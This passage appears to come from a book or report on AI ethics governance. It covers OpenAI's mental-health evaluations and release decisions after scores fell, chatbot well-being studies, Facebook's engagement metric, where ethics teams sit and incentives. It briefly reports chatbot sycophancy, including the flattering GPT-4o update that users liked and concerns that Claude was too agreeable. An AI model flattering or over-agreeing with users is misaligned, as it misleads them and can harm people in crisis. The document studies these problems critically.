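Within six months, OpenAI had extended its measurements from flattery to users' mental health. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who showed possible signs of three problems in a given week: 0.07% for psychosis or mania, 0.15% for explicit suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages come to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

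Such figures are uncertain because the conversations are rare. If 1,500 of a million users were planning suicide, a detector that classifies 99% of people correctly would flag 1,485 of them, along with 9,985 people who weren't. About seven in eight flags would be wrong. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change its estimates considerably.

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of good and bad replies with help from mental health experts, and used them both to train the model and to grade it. It then compared the August 15, 2025 version of its default model with an October 3 update. On difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and delusions, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. OpenAI estimated that unacceptable replies in real conversations fell by 65% for mental health and about 80% for emotional reliance.

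Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared the update with the older GPT-4o and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, depending on the topic. This is a smaller improvement, though against a different model. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies, which isn't especially high for a choice between desirable and undesirable. But all the results show improvement, so the model's replies very probably got better by the company's definitions. OpenAI measured what ChatGPT wrote, not what happened to users, so the results don't show how many people felt better or got help.

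OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update's hallucination rate on a test of short factual questions was slightly worse, rising from 49% to 52%. Most people would probably accept that increase in exchange for a large improvement in replies to people in crisis, but they can compare the two only because OpenAI reported both.

OpenAI also tested whether safety summaries, which help ChatGPT notice risks that become clear only over time, had side effects on ordinary conversations. Users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

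### What OpenAI did when scores fell

OpenAI made emotional reliance and mental health emergencies part of its standard tests for new models, so later system cards (the reports it publishes with its models) show how it handled worse scores. Two of these are *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026). The percentages below are shares of acceptable replies in deliberately difficult conversations.

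| New model and topic | Before | After | Results with real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1 Instant, mental health** | 94.4% | 88.3% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| **GPT-5.1 Instant, emotional reliance** | 98.6% | 94.5% | Worse, low confidence |
| **GPT-5.1 Thinking, emotional reliance** | 81.2% | 78.5% | Better, high confidence |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, self-harm** | 96.7% | 90.1% | No increase in bad replies observed |

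OpenAI released all three models. GPT-5.6 Sol's decline is the most worrying, because its share of unacceptable replies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant change. In the test, simulated users tried to draw the model into bad replies over a long conversation. OpenAI said it would investigate why the results differed from those with real users.

The difficult conversations are close to a worst case, so a lower test score may have little effect on ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol also made about 60% fewer factual errors than the model it replaced, including on medical questions. People may have gained more from that than they lost, so the release could well have been the right decision.

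The results with real users are weak support for it, though. OpenAI said its measurements for GPT-5.1 had "wide error bars" because bad replies are so rare and A/B tests so small. The 2026 account gives no sample size or confidence interval for the self-harm result, so a reader can't tell whether the test could have detected an increase. Neither account states how large a fall in scores would have stopped the release. Setting a margin before anyone knew the scores would have settled that.

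Scores are also difficult to compare over time because the tests change. OpenAI gave the August version of its default model a score of 50.7% for emotional reliance in October 2025 and 68.8% in November.

The scores have also recovered after falls. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 improved on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety test. But a company that compares each model only with the previous one could let standards slip over a series of small declines, none of them significant. It can avoid this by also setting a fixed minimum score.

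### Measuring what happens to people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 981 people by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also assigned people to choose their own topics, follow personal prompts (such as what they were grateful for) or follow impersonal ones. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

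After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent at the end than those who used text. People who followed personal prompts were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less.

Much of the public worry about chatbots concerns this last finding, but it provides the weakest evidence of causation. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topics at random, but people chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. To find out whether long use does harm, a company could give randomly chosen users a daily limit or reminders to stop.

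Adjusting for time may also make the voices look safer than they are. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.35 for text. If the voice harms people by keeping them talking, an analysis that holds time constant leaves that harm out. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse for people than not using it.

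The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used data that only OpenAI had. The researchers ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to detect signs of loneliness, dependence and similar problems, and no person read the conversations. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

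A guardrail based on the average user could therefore miss serious problems among the heaviest users. A company could set a separate guardrail for the top tenth of users by time spent, although it would need a larger test to include enough of them.

Classifiers detect only the categories that people define in advance. Anthropic has a more open-ended method called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, and software groups similar descriptions. A model then gives each group a title and summary that leave out personal details, and the system discards groups that are too small. Analysts can see, for instance, that many people ask about a certain illness without reading anyone's messages.

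In June 2025, Anthropic used Clio to study emotional conversations with its chatbot Claude. It found that 2.9% of conversations were about emotional support, advice or companionship, and that companionship and romantic or sexual roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Users tended to sound slightly more positive by the end of these conversations, but Anthropic cautioned that this didn't show a lasting benefit. Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, which could mean that most requests were reasonable or that Claude was too agreeable.

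About 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, according to an internal OpenAI document described in a New York Times report, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. Nearly half of these conversations were about relationships and other problems between people, and OpenAI's researchers warned that the advice could inflame emotions. The two companies' figures cover different products, periods and categories, so they don't show that ChatGPT users seek advice five times as often.

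User reports can reveal problems that no analyst thought to look for, but they are a poor guide to how common a problem is. People who enjoy flattery from a chatbot don't complain about it, and other people it affects, such as a spouse they are arguing with, can't rate the conversation. Reports are more useful as material for tests. OpenAI, for example, collects conversations that users have flagged for factual errors and checks whether new models make similar mistakes.

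### Error rates by group

Some harms fall mainly on one group, and an overall figure can hide them, as it did for the facial analysis products in *Gender Shades*. A company can make each group's error rate a guardrail, but sample size is again a problem for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of users, a test with 160,000 people in each arm includes only 8,000 of them per arm. The team could reliably detect a rise in errors from 5% to about 6% in that group, compared with a rise to about 5.2% in the full sample. The team can recruit more people from the group or test the system on a prepared set of examples.

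Someone also has to decide which errors to compare. When ProPublica reported that the program that scored defendants wrongly labelled Black people high-risk more often than white people, the program's developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* that if groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program can't give them equally accurate high-risk labels and also equal rates of both false positives and false negatives. More data won't resolve this conflict, because people have to decide which mistake is worse.

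### When a measure becomes a target

All of these measures face a general objection. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The usual version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, thumbs-up ratings are a reasonable sign of helpful answers until engineers train a model to get more of them.

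This can happen even to a measure meant to improve people's lives, as it did at Facebook. In January 2018, the company announced that its News Feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research suggesting that contact with friends and family is better for people than passive reading and watching. Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021 showed that Facebook was also worried about a fall in comments and other activity.

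An early version of Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the users were to each other. An angry argument could therefore score as high as a friendly conversation. According to the Wall Street Journal, Facebook's researchers found that false, toxic and violent content was unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards more negative posts because those now did better.

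Facebook staff thought that relying on the company's "meaningful social interactions" metric rewarded bad content. Its data scientists proposed changes, and the company applied some of them to posts about politics and health. But an internal memo from April 2020 reported that Zuckerberg didn't want to extend one of these changes more widely if it meant a material loss in the metric.

The documents show how the formula affected what people posted and saw, but not that the ranking change caused political division, which Facebook said in reply had been growing for decades before social media. The Washington Post reported that when Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight to zero in 2020, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before.

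Goodhart's observation is a reason to choose and check measures carefully rather than abandon them, because a company that doesn't measure human outcomes will still measure return visits. Guardrails are somewhat less vulnerable than targets because teams aren't rewarded for raising them further. But a team under pressure can still find ways to keep a guardrail metric just within its allowed margin.

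It helps to base release decisions on different measures from those used in training. OpenAI's mental health tests are open to question because the same definitions guided both training and grading. Outside clinicians who wrote their own criteria would provide a better check. A company can also correct for known ways of inflating a score. Long answers tend to score better on OpenAI's health tests because they have more chances to include something the graders want, so the company deducts points for length. This lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the test for professional use from 56.6 to 54.0.

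### Giving expert judgement weight

Some outcomes that matter are hard to turn into metrics. A team can count how often a chatbot suggests talking to a friend, but it's much harder to measure whether someone is losing the habit of working things out with other people. New problems also have no metric at first. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's testers noticed a problem that the company had no test for.

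If one tester's unease could stop a release, though, few models would ship. Testers may dislike a change only because it is unfamiliar, and OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had raised similar worries about updates that turned out well. A company could find out how often such worries are justified by recording each one before a launch and reviewing it months later.

A company could also turn a vague concern into a test. A manager could ask the tester who found GPT-4o slightly off to share the conversations that gave that impression, and to predict what the model would do in other conversations if the impression were right. Someone could then write 50 prompts in which the user is plainly making a mistake, and count how often the old and new versions each agree with the user. This might take a day or two, which is a small delay for an update that would reach 500 million people.

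For this to happen reliably, the company needs a rule that doesn't depend on a manager's discretion. It could ask testers to write down their views before they see the A/B results or hear each other's opinions. If two testers raise the same concern, the company would delay the launch until somebody had investigated and written down what they found. For subjects such as suicide or eating disorders, the testers should include clinicians. When clinicians disagree about a reply, as OpenAI's did on about a quarter of the replies, the company should look at the reasons before averaging their scores.

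In the earlier example, the new chatbot brings back 500,000 more users and seriously harms 10,000 more people. Even if the company measured both effects perfectly, it could not use statistics to determine how many returning users would justify one case of harm. Whoever sets the guardrail's margin makes that decision, often without describing it that way. A data scientist may choose the margin to keep the test a convenient size, but someone with the authority to take responsibility for the harm should make the choice.

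## Ownership: where ethics staff sit and who answers for outcomes

Many companies have never said who is responsible for choosing a guardrail's margin. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who work on responsible AI in 19 organisations. One who had tried to raise unfairness and harm at work said, "we run into 'Whose job is this?'"

### Analysing, deciding and answering

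Ownership is hard to settle partly because it covers three jobs. Someone has to work out how a system affects people, and someone has to decide what to do about it, which may mean delaying a release or spending money. If the system still harms people, someone has to answer for it by explaining what happened, putting it right and accepting the consequences of a careless decision.

At the retailer with the hiring filter, a data scientist could do the analysis, the head of recruitment could decide whether to keep using the filter, and a named executive could answer to the board for its effect on applicants. Companies usually hire ethicists to do analysis. If colleagues then treat ethics as the ethicist's problem, the ethicist seems to be responsible for other people's decisions, and the people who make those decisions don't have to answer for them.

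*Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, draws on interviews with "ethics owners", the staff in Silicon Valley companies who handle ethical problems across the business. It argues that three beliefs common in the industry limit what they can do. Engineers tend to think that clever, well-meaning people can judge ethical questions without special training. They expect problems to have technical solutions, so they prefer a checklist or a piece of software to debating whether to build something. They also assume a company can be ethical only as far as the market allows. On this account, an ethics owner can get engineers to use a bias-testing tool fairly easily but will struggle to stop a profitable product.

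Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019, 14 worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Several said that colleagues listened to them because they were senior, so the company would lose that influence when they left. A data scientist who had volunteered said that more senior people made the decisions and weren't open to scrutiny. Most interviewees worked in the United States, and the researchers found them through contacts and recommendations. Companies have created many formal roles since 2019, so there are probably fewer volunteers now. Even then, some interviewees described firmer arrangements, such as procedures for holding teams to their commitments and ways to raise concerns with management.

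Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary AI company should change. Several groups wanted many people to be able to veto a system, including individual employees with whistleblower protection, internal committees, investors and board members. Under this proposal, nobody could overrule a decision to stop. The idea was untested, and it came from attendees who already cared about the subject, not from the interviews.

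When people at several levels can veto a project, a warning can still stop it even if one manager is unreceptive. But each added veto also makes it more likely that a good project is blocked by mistake. If ten people each wrongly block 5% of good projects, and their mistakes are unrelated, the company loses about 40% of its good projects (1 − 0.95¹⁰). That loss might be bearable, because the workshop groups mainly considered whether a company should use AI for a purpose at all, which comes up once per project rather than at every release. A shared veto still doesn't settle who answers for a system that nobody stopped, since each person can blame the others.

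### One finding, four arrangements

Suppose the supplier of the retailer's language model replaces it six months after the filter goes live. Group A's pass rate stays at 30%, but group B's falls from 25% back to 21%, so the ratio drops from 0.83 to 0.70. If 10,000 people from group B apply each year, 400 fewer will pass. How soon the retailer notices, and whether anyone acts, depends partly on where its ethics staff sit.

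A central office of specialists would apply the same test to every system in the company, and its staff wouldn't depend on the head of recruitment for promotion. But if the office tests each system every three months, about 100 people could miss out before it notices the fall. The office then sends a report to a product team that didn't ask for one and has a full list of tasks. The team may reply that the office doesn't understand recruitment. The finding can easily go unaddressed, because the office has done its job by writing the report and nobody in the product team has agreed to act on it.

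A specialist who works inside the product team could watch the pass rates as they come in and would probably spot the fall within a month or so. The specialist would also know which engineer to ask, and might have the old model running again the same day. The weakness of this arrangement is that the product manager is also the specialist's boss and can delay the repair until after the next release. People outside the team may then never hear about the problem, even if their own software relies on the same supplier.

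Microsoft combines a central office with representatives in its engineering divisions. The Office of Responsible AI writes the company's rules, and the representatives, called "champions", help product teams apply them and refer difficult cases to the office. In May 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that nearly 350 people at the company worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs.

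If the retailer worked this way, the product team would tell its champion about the fall. The champion would recognise that the filter affects people's chances of a job and refer the case to the central office, which could require a repair and warn other divisions about the supplier. This would give the retailer both local knowledge and a common standard, but the finding would have to pass through more people. The product team may treat the new model as routine maintenance and not mention it. The champion, who has other work and needs to get on with the team, may decide that the original approval still applies. The central office may be slow to reach the case if it gets hundreds a year, as Microsoft's does.

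A case at Microsoft shows how hard it is for outsiders to trace what happens to an ethics team's findings. The company's ethics and society team was a separate group that helped product teams turn principles into designs. In 2022, it reviewed Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. According to a March 2023 report by the newsletter Platformer, the team warned in a memo that the tool could threaten artists' livelihoods by imitating their styles, and suggested blocking requests that named living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking those requests. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible-AI staff. Both accounts could be true if the warning reached people who could act on it and they chose a different remedy. But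 the public doesn't know who made that choice or whether they had to give a reason.

A company can also make everyone responsible. At the retailer, an engineer might see the supplier's email about the new model, a recruiter might notice a change in the applications that come through, and a store manager might hear a complaint. Each knows part of the problem and can reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with it. Engineers make ethically important choices every day, and no specialist can be present for all of them, so it helps to have everyone look out for problems. But shared responsibility works badly for deciding who should fix them. Research on corporate diversity programmes also suggests that it matters whether a company makes particular people responsible.

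### Teams that companies closed or moved

These arrangements often don't last. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and closed its machine learning ethics team the following month, in layoffs that removed about half the company's staff. The team had confirmed the bias in Twitter's image cropping tool, and the team's head, Rumman Chowdhury, had been one of Rakova's co-authors. Musk said there was no choice when the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Joan Deitchman, a former member of the team, pointed out that it had been studying which posts Twitter's algorithms amplified and pushing for more openness about the algorithms, which Musk had said he wanted too. A separate ethics team is easy to cut in a financial crisis because closing it doesn't immediately stop any product from working.

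Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023, while cutting 10,000 jobs across the company. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Platformer obtained a recording in which a vice president, John Montgomery, told the team that Microsoft's leadership was pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, and that the team's work was moving into individual product teams. Microsoft said that the Office of Responsible AI remained and that it had added people elsewhere. Former members replied that the office wrote the rules and their team had shown engineers how to apply them to particular designs.

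In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. The company said this would bring them closer to product development and that it would keep investing in safety. Critics saw the change as the loss of a separate voice, though the loss may have been small. Business Insider had already reported that earlier layoffs had greatly reduced the team, that it had little autonomy, and that it had to negotiate at length before it could put its ideas into practice.

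OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times. In May 2024 it dissolved a team on controlling very capable AI, after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. It disbanded a team on readiness for advanced AI that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced he was leaving, and OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Critics said a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product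 than one that reports separately.

Chloé Bakalar, reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, left the same month without a successor. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, she had worked on how to develop models ethically, how people interact with AI and whether machines could be conscious. OpenAI replied that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams considered it while building models.

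Bakalar had similarly told a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI developer should have a single person as its moral centre, though her own job was to lead the work. Several teams with the right expertise can share the analysis without her, but somebody still has to notice when none of them has asked how a new feature will affect users' relationships.

Her departure is weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about ethics. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes a wider leadership change before an expected stock market listing. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer also left, and one source called the departures an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* criticizes the trend but warns against assuming, without evidence, that the safety staff left over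 a shared disagreement. In August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its Astra model to strengthen its security, so someone there could still delay a model, at least over the risk of hacking.

Google has moved responsibility staff both into and out of Google DeepMind. In April 2024, the company said in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving the responsible-AI teams in its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026, it decided to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The move was part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September.

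Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models, including cybersecurity threats. Staff also worried about losing access, and Google refused requests to transfer, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which credits the Wall Street Journal with the story. Google denied that the move would weaken the team's work.

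The employees' fears are reasonable, because this move could distance the team from the models without making it independent. A group in global affairs no longer answers to the people who build the models, but it answers to people whose job is to present the company favourably to governments. They may want a risk to sound smaller than it is, especially while a law is under discussion.

Google's earlier Responsible Innovation team is a counterexample, though. It also sat in global affairs, in an office for compliance and integrity, and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard, according to OODA Loop, a site that summarised Wired's reporting. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI also combines reviews with policy work. Google's reviews show that a team in global affairs can examine products if the company's procedures require it, although their number doesn't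 show that they changed anything. The open questions about the 90-person team are whether it can still test models before release and whether a release still needs its approval.

### When other firms supply the parts

Even a company with a clear internal structure may be unable to trace a harm to its source, because most AI products contain parts that other firms made. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open source projects. They call accountability "dislocated" because participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm but almost always thought dealing with it was a job for someone outside their own team.

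They trace it largely to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that engineers can use a part without knowing how it works. A camera system that detects intruders at a power plant might start as academic research, become a free pretrained model, and pass to a contractor who adapts it to the plant's equipment. The researcher may never hear of the power plant, and the contractor may know nothing about the people in the original training images.

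People saw their responsibility differently depending on where they worked in this chain. A researcher who had developed a general method for improving models couldn't think of any misuse specific to it. Another participant compared such work to making machines that make pipes, which someone else might turn into gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation knew that translations could be biased, but he thought the client who put a system into service was ultimately responsible. Further along, a technical lead at a firm making virtual reality software for defence customers could clearly see how it would be used. He was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". He also worried about relying on Facebook's headsets because he didn't trust Facebook.

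Widder and Nafus don't think their participants were making excuses. The participants could see harms when they stepped out of their role as engineers, and modularity has real benefits, because no one can understand every part of a large system. Engineers can't be expected to foresee every use, so Widder and Nafus suggest that firms build closer relationships along the chain, with each contributing what it knows from its own position. All but one of the participants were men, and the interviews took place before companies began building so many products on a few large language models. That shift has probably made the problem worse, since one model can now end up in thousands of products.

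Even firms that want to take responsibility for a problem sometimes can't see it, because it arises too far away in the supply chain. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, introduced the term "accountability horizon" for this limit. An engineer who thinks that bias is the client's job can be given a share of the responsibility, but a firm that can't see the problem needs information from others, which it usually has to secure in a contract.

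In the hiring example, four firms each know something that the others don't:

| Firm | What it can see | What it can't see | What a contract could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retailer** | Pass rates for each group | Why the new model scores people differently | Monthly tests, with results sent to the model supplier |
| **Model supplier** | What changed between versions | How its customers use the scores | Notice of a new model, and access to the old one until customers have tested the replacement |
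| **Labelling firm** | The instructions its workers follow | Which products the labels end up in | A way for workers to report an instruction that seems biased |
| **Job website** | Who saw the advertisement | What the filter does with applications | Figures on who saw the advertisement and who applied |

A retailer may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a large AI developer that sells to everyone under the same contract. It then has to protect applicants by testing every new version itself and keeping a way to operate without the filter. The retailer should also be the firm that answers to applicants, because it chose to use the filter, and a rejected applicant has no dealings with the model supplier and probably doesn't know it exists. If the supplier is at fault, the retailer can take that up with it afterwards.

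### Closeness to the product and independence from it

Companies have a good argument for moving ethics staff into product teams. Someone who works with the engineers every day hears about choices before they are final, and the engineers are more likely to trust a colleague who understands the product.

The critics also argue, with good reason, that people who share a team's deadlines and successes tend to adopt its view of acceptable risk, even without pressure. An outside group finds it easier to say no, but it learns less about the team's work and learns it later.

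A company can decide separately where specialists work, what they can see, who sets their pay, and whether a release needs their approval, though the two sides often argue as if it had to trade closeness against independence. The retailer's specialist could sit with the product team and see all its data while the central office decides on the specialist's promotions. Reports of any fall below the four-fifths benchmark could go to the product manager and the central office at once, so that neither could quietly set them aside. Having two bosses who sometimes disagree would be uncomfortable and take up time, which seems worthwhile for a system that affects people's income or health but not for one that suggests meeting rooms.

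No study has compared outcomes for users under these designs. The closures between 2022 and 2026 don't provide that comparison, because they coincided with layoffs, changes of leadership and a rush to release generative AI. The case for placing ethics staff in product teams but giving them a separate reporting line therefore rests on how findings get lost rather than on measured results. This arrangement also requires a company large enough to have a central office. In a start-up with 20 employees, everybody ultimately reports to the founders, so any independent view has to come from outside.

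In a company of any size, the executive who gets the credit when a product succeeds should usually also answer for the harm it causes. If the head of ethics answers for it instead, that executive can take profitable risks and leave someone else to explain the results.

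## Incentives: why findings are acted on or ignored

Suppose the retailer's product manager learns, two weeks before the hiring filter's release, that it passes 30% of group A but only 21% of group B. Finding the cause and testing a repair would take another six weeks. That delay would make the manager miss the quarter's main goal, lose a $20,000 bonus and disappoint an executive who has already promised the filter to the stores. Releasing on time would help the manager get promoted.

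The filter would harm applicants in group B, who wouldn't know it had treated them differently. The manager would suffer only if somebody later traced the gap to the decision to release it. If that cost the manager $100,000 in lost earnings, a delay costing $20,000 would make financial sense only when the chance of discovery was above 20%. At a 5% chance, releasing the filter has an expected cost of $5,000.

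Many managers would delay a release anyway because they care about the applicants, but they would lose their bonus. The company could prevent this by still paying the bonus when a delay is justified. It could also keep records that make a careless release easier to trace, though its lawyers may not like having them.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes how these pressures affect the staff who report problems. Most of its 25 interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI, at firms with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. The study identifies three barriers: companies put launches first, the results of ethics work are hard to quantify, and frequent reorganisations break up working relationships.

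Product managers control a team's time and money, and senior leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Ethics staff rarely met open hostility, but one recalled teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would defend an ethics team that got in the way of a launch, because senior people had no incentive to. A director outside the ethics team said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company already reviewed launches. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

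Companies also steer teams with a few main numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and tend to judge employees by how much they raise those numbers. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than limiting it. He never saw such proof, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement by default.

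The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this kind of problem in 1991. If a job combines a task that is easy to measure with one that is hard to measure, a large reward for the first draws effort away from the second. The employer can look for a better measure of the neglected task or reduce the reward for the other. Several of the ethics staff interviewed were working on better measures. Smaller launch bonuses might be easier to introduce, because they wouldn't require measuring fairness first.

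The intern also had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had already tried. Reorganisations like this disrupt ethics work more than other work because ethics staff have little formal authority and depend on colleagues who know and trust them.

Without a procedure that stops a launch, somebody has to speak up and hope for support. One interviewee had started the AI ethics work at his previous employer but left because he expected to discover a problem just before or after a launch and then "basically need to be the whistleblower", with no protection. Interviewees said the pressure was often worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were more likely to feel they had to object and sometimes met hostility when they did.

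These are mostly ethics workers' accounts of other people's motives. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some product managers don't act on findings because they never receive them, a problem that changing their bonuses wouldn't fix.

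### Ethics work under other names

One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer examined how well this approach works. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 American AI ethics professionals from eight companies, three with 300 to 3,000 employees and five with 80,000 to 300,000. They asked whether these professionals had established new procedures and whether the procedures had changed any products.

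The interviewees had been more successful at getting problems measured than at getting them fixed. Some had built fairness measures into their company's system for A/B tests, for example, but one said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Measuring a problem seldom disrupts anyone's work, whereas fixing it may delay a product team or force it to drop a feature. One applied scientist's team had three months to reduce the harms of a major product before its launch. The scientist was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

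Ethics staff had more success when they could describe a problem as a legal risk, a product fault or a public crisis. According to one interviewee, a single lawyer who says regulation requires a change can override any amount of executive disagreement. Others presented bias as a poor user experience. Ethics staff briefly gained more control during elections or after bad publicity, and emergency fixes sometimes grew into lasting projects.

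Companies tended to give lower priority to concerns that didn't fit these descriptions. One team had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until its company moved it to legal compliance. An engineer wanted to promote local civic content, but the product team resisted because that content was too small a share of the platform's total to affect its main goals. A company can also reduce its own risk in ways that hurt people. If it blocks words for certain identities, its chatbot will produce fewer insults, but people with those identities may be unable to discuss their own lives with it.

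A manager who worked on fairness said that if a change carries no legal risk in the near or medium term and would clearly make the product do worse, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version a company can release.

Some interviewees accepted this division of power. The scientist with three months to work was frustrated by product teams' compromises, but still thought product managers should decide, because they also have to consider a model's benefits and costs. That reasoning is fair for trade-offs between users' interests, but less persuasive when the people who gain from a release are different from the people it harms.

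### The business case

If ethics work succeeds mainly when it helps the business, perhaps companies should justify it that way from the start. The argument is that other support doesn't last. A new chief executive may not share the old one's values, and a recession makes optional work easy to cut. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that ethics teams' work "really can be wiped out overnight". If a team can show that it prevents lawsuits or wins customers, its critics have to explain why the company should give up the money the team saves or earns.

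The argument works well for faults that customers notice and dislike. Several product managers in the study thought their companies couldn't sell new AI features without making them safer first. The facial analysis companies in *Gender Shades* improved their products' overall accuracy when they fixed the errors on darker-skinned women.

Commercial incentives work badly when a harm is profitable or falls on people who aren't customers. Users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, and rejected job applicants don't buy hiring software. The political scientist David Vogel made a similar argument about corporate responsibility in general in *The Market for Virtue* (2005), concluding that it is profitable for some companies in some circumstances but that markets don't reliably reward it.

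A business case for ethics may not last. Some of the interviewees who had promoted ethics as good business reported that product teams stopped working with them when money became tight. Defenders of the business case can reply that moral commitments have fared no better, and the closures of ethics teams since 2022 support that reply. A company that takes both points seriously would use the business case wherever it is true. It would separately decide which harms it won't cause for profit, before it knows what a repair would cost.

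### Goals, pay and budgets

Some ethics teams have tried to change product teams' goals directly. Interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* described joint targets and working agreements, which helped them get consistent cooperation. Deng and colleagues also found companies where documentation counts towards some employees' performance targets. This is evidence that companies can adopt such goals, but nobody has measured whether they reduce harm, and rewarding documentation may only produce more documents.

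Promotion rules that protect managers who delay a project for good reason are still mostly a proposal. The retailer could let its product manager keep a good rating if the central office confirms that the delay was justified. That check would also stop managers from passing off ordinary lateness as an ethical decision. The rule would cost little and remove the conflict in the opening example, but no study has tested it at an AI company.

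Cybersecurity offers a closer precedent for using executive pay as an incentive. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into senior American officials' email through Microsoft's systems, and a government review board later called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft then made cybersecurity a third of the individual performance part of its senior leaders' bonuses, starting in July 2024. It also gave every employee a security goal that could affect promotion and pay.

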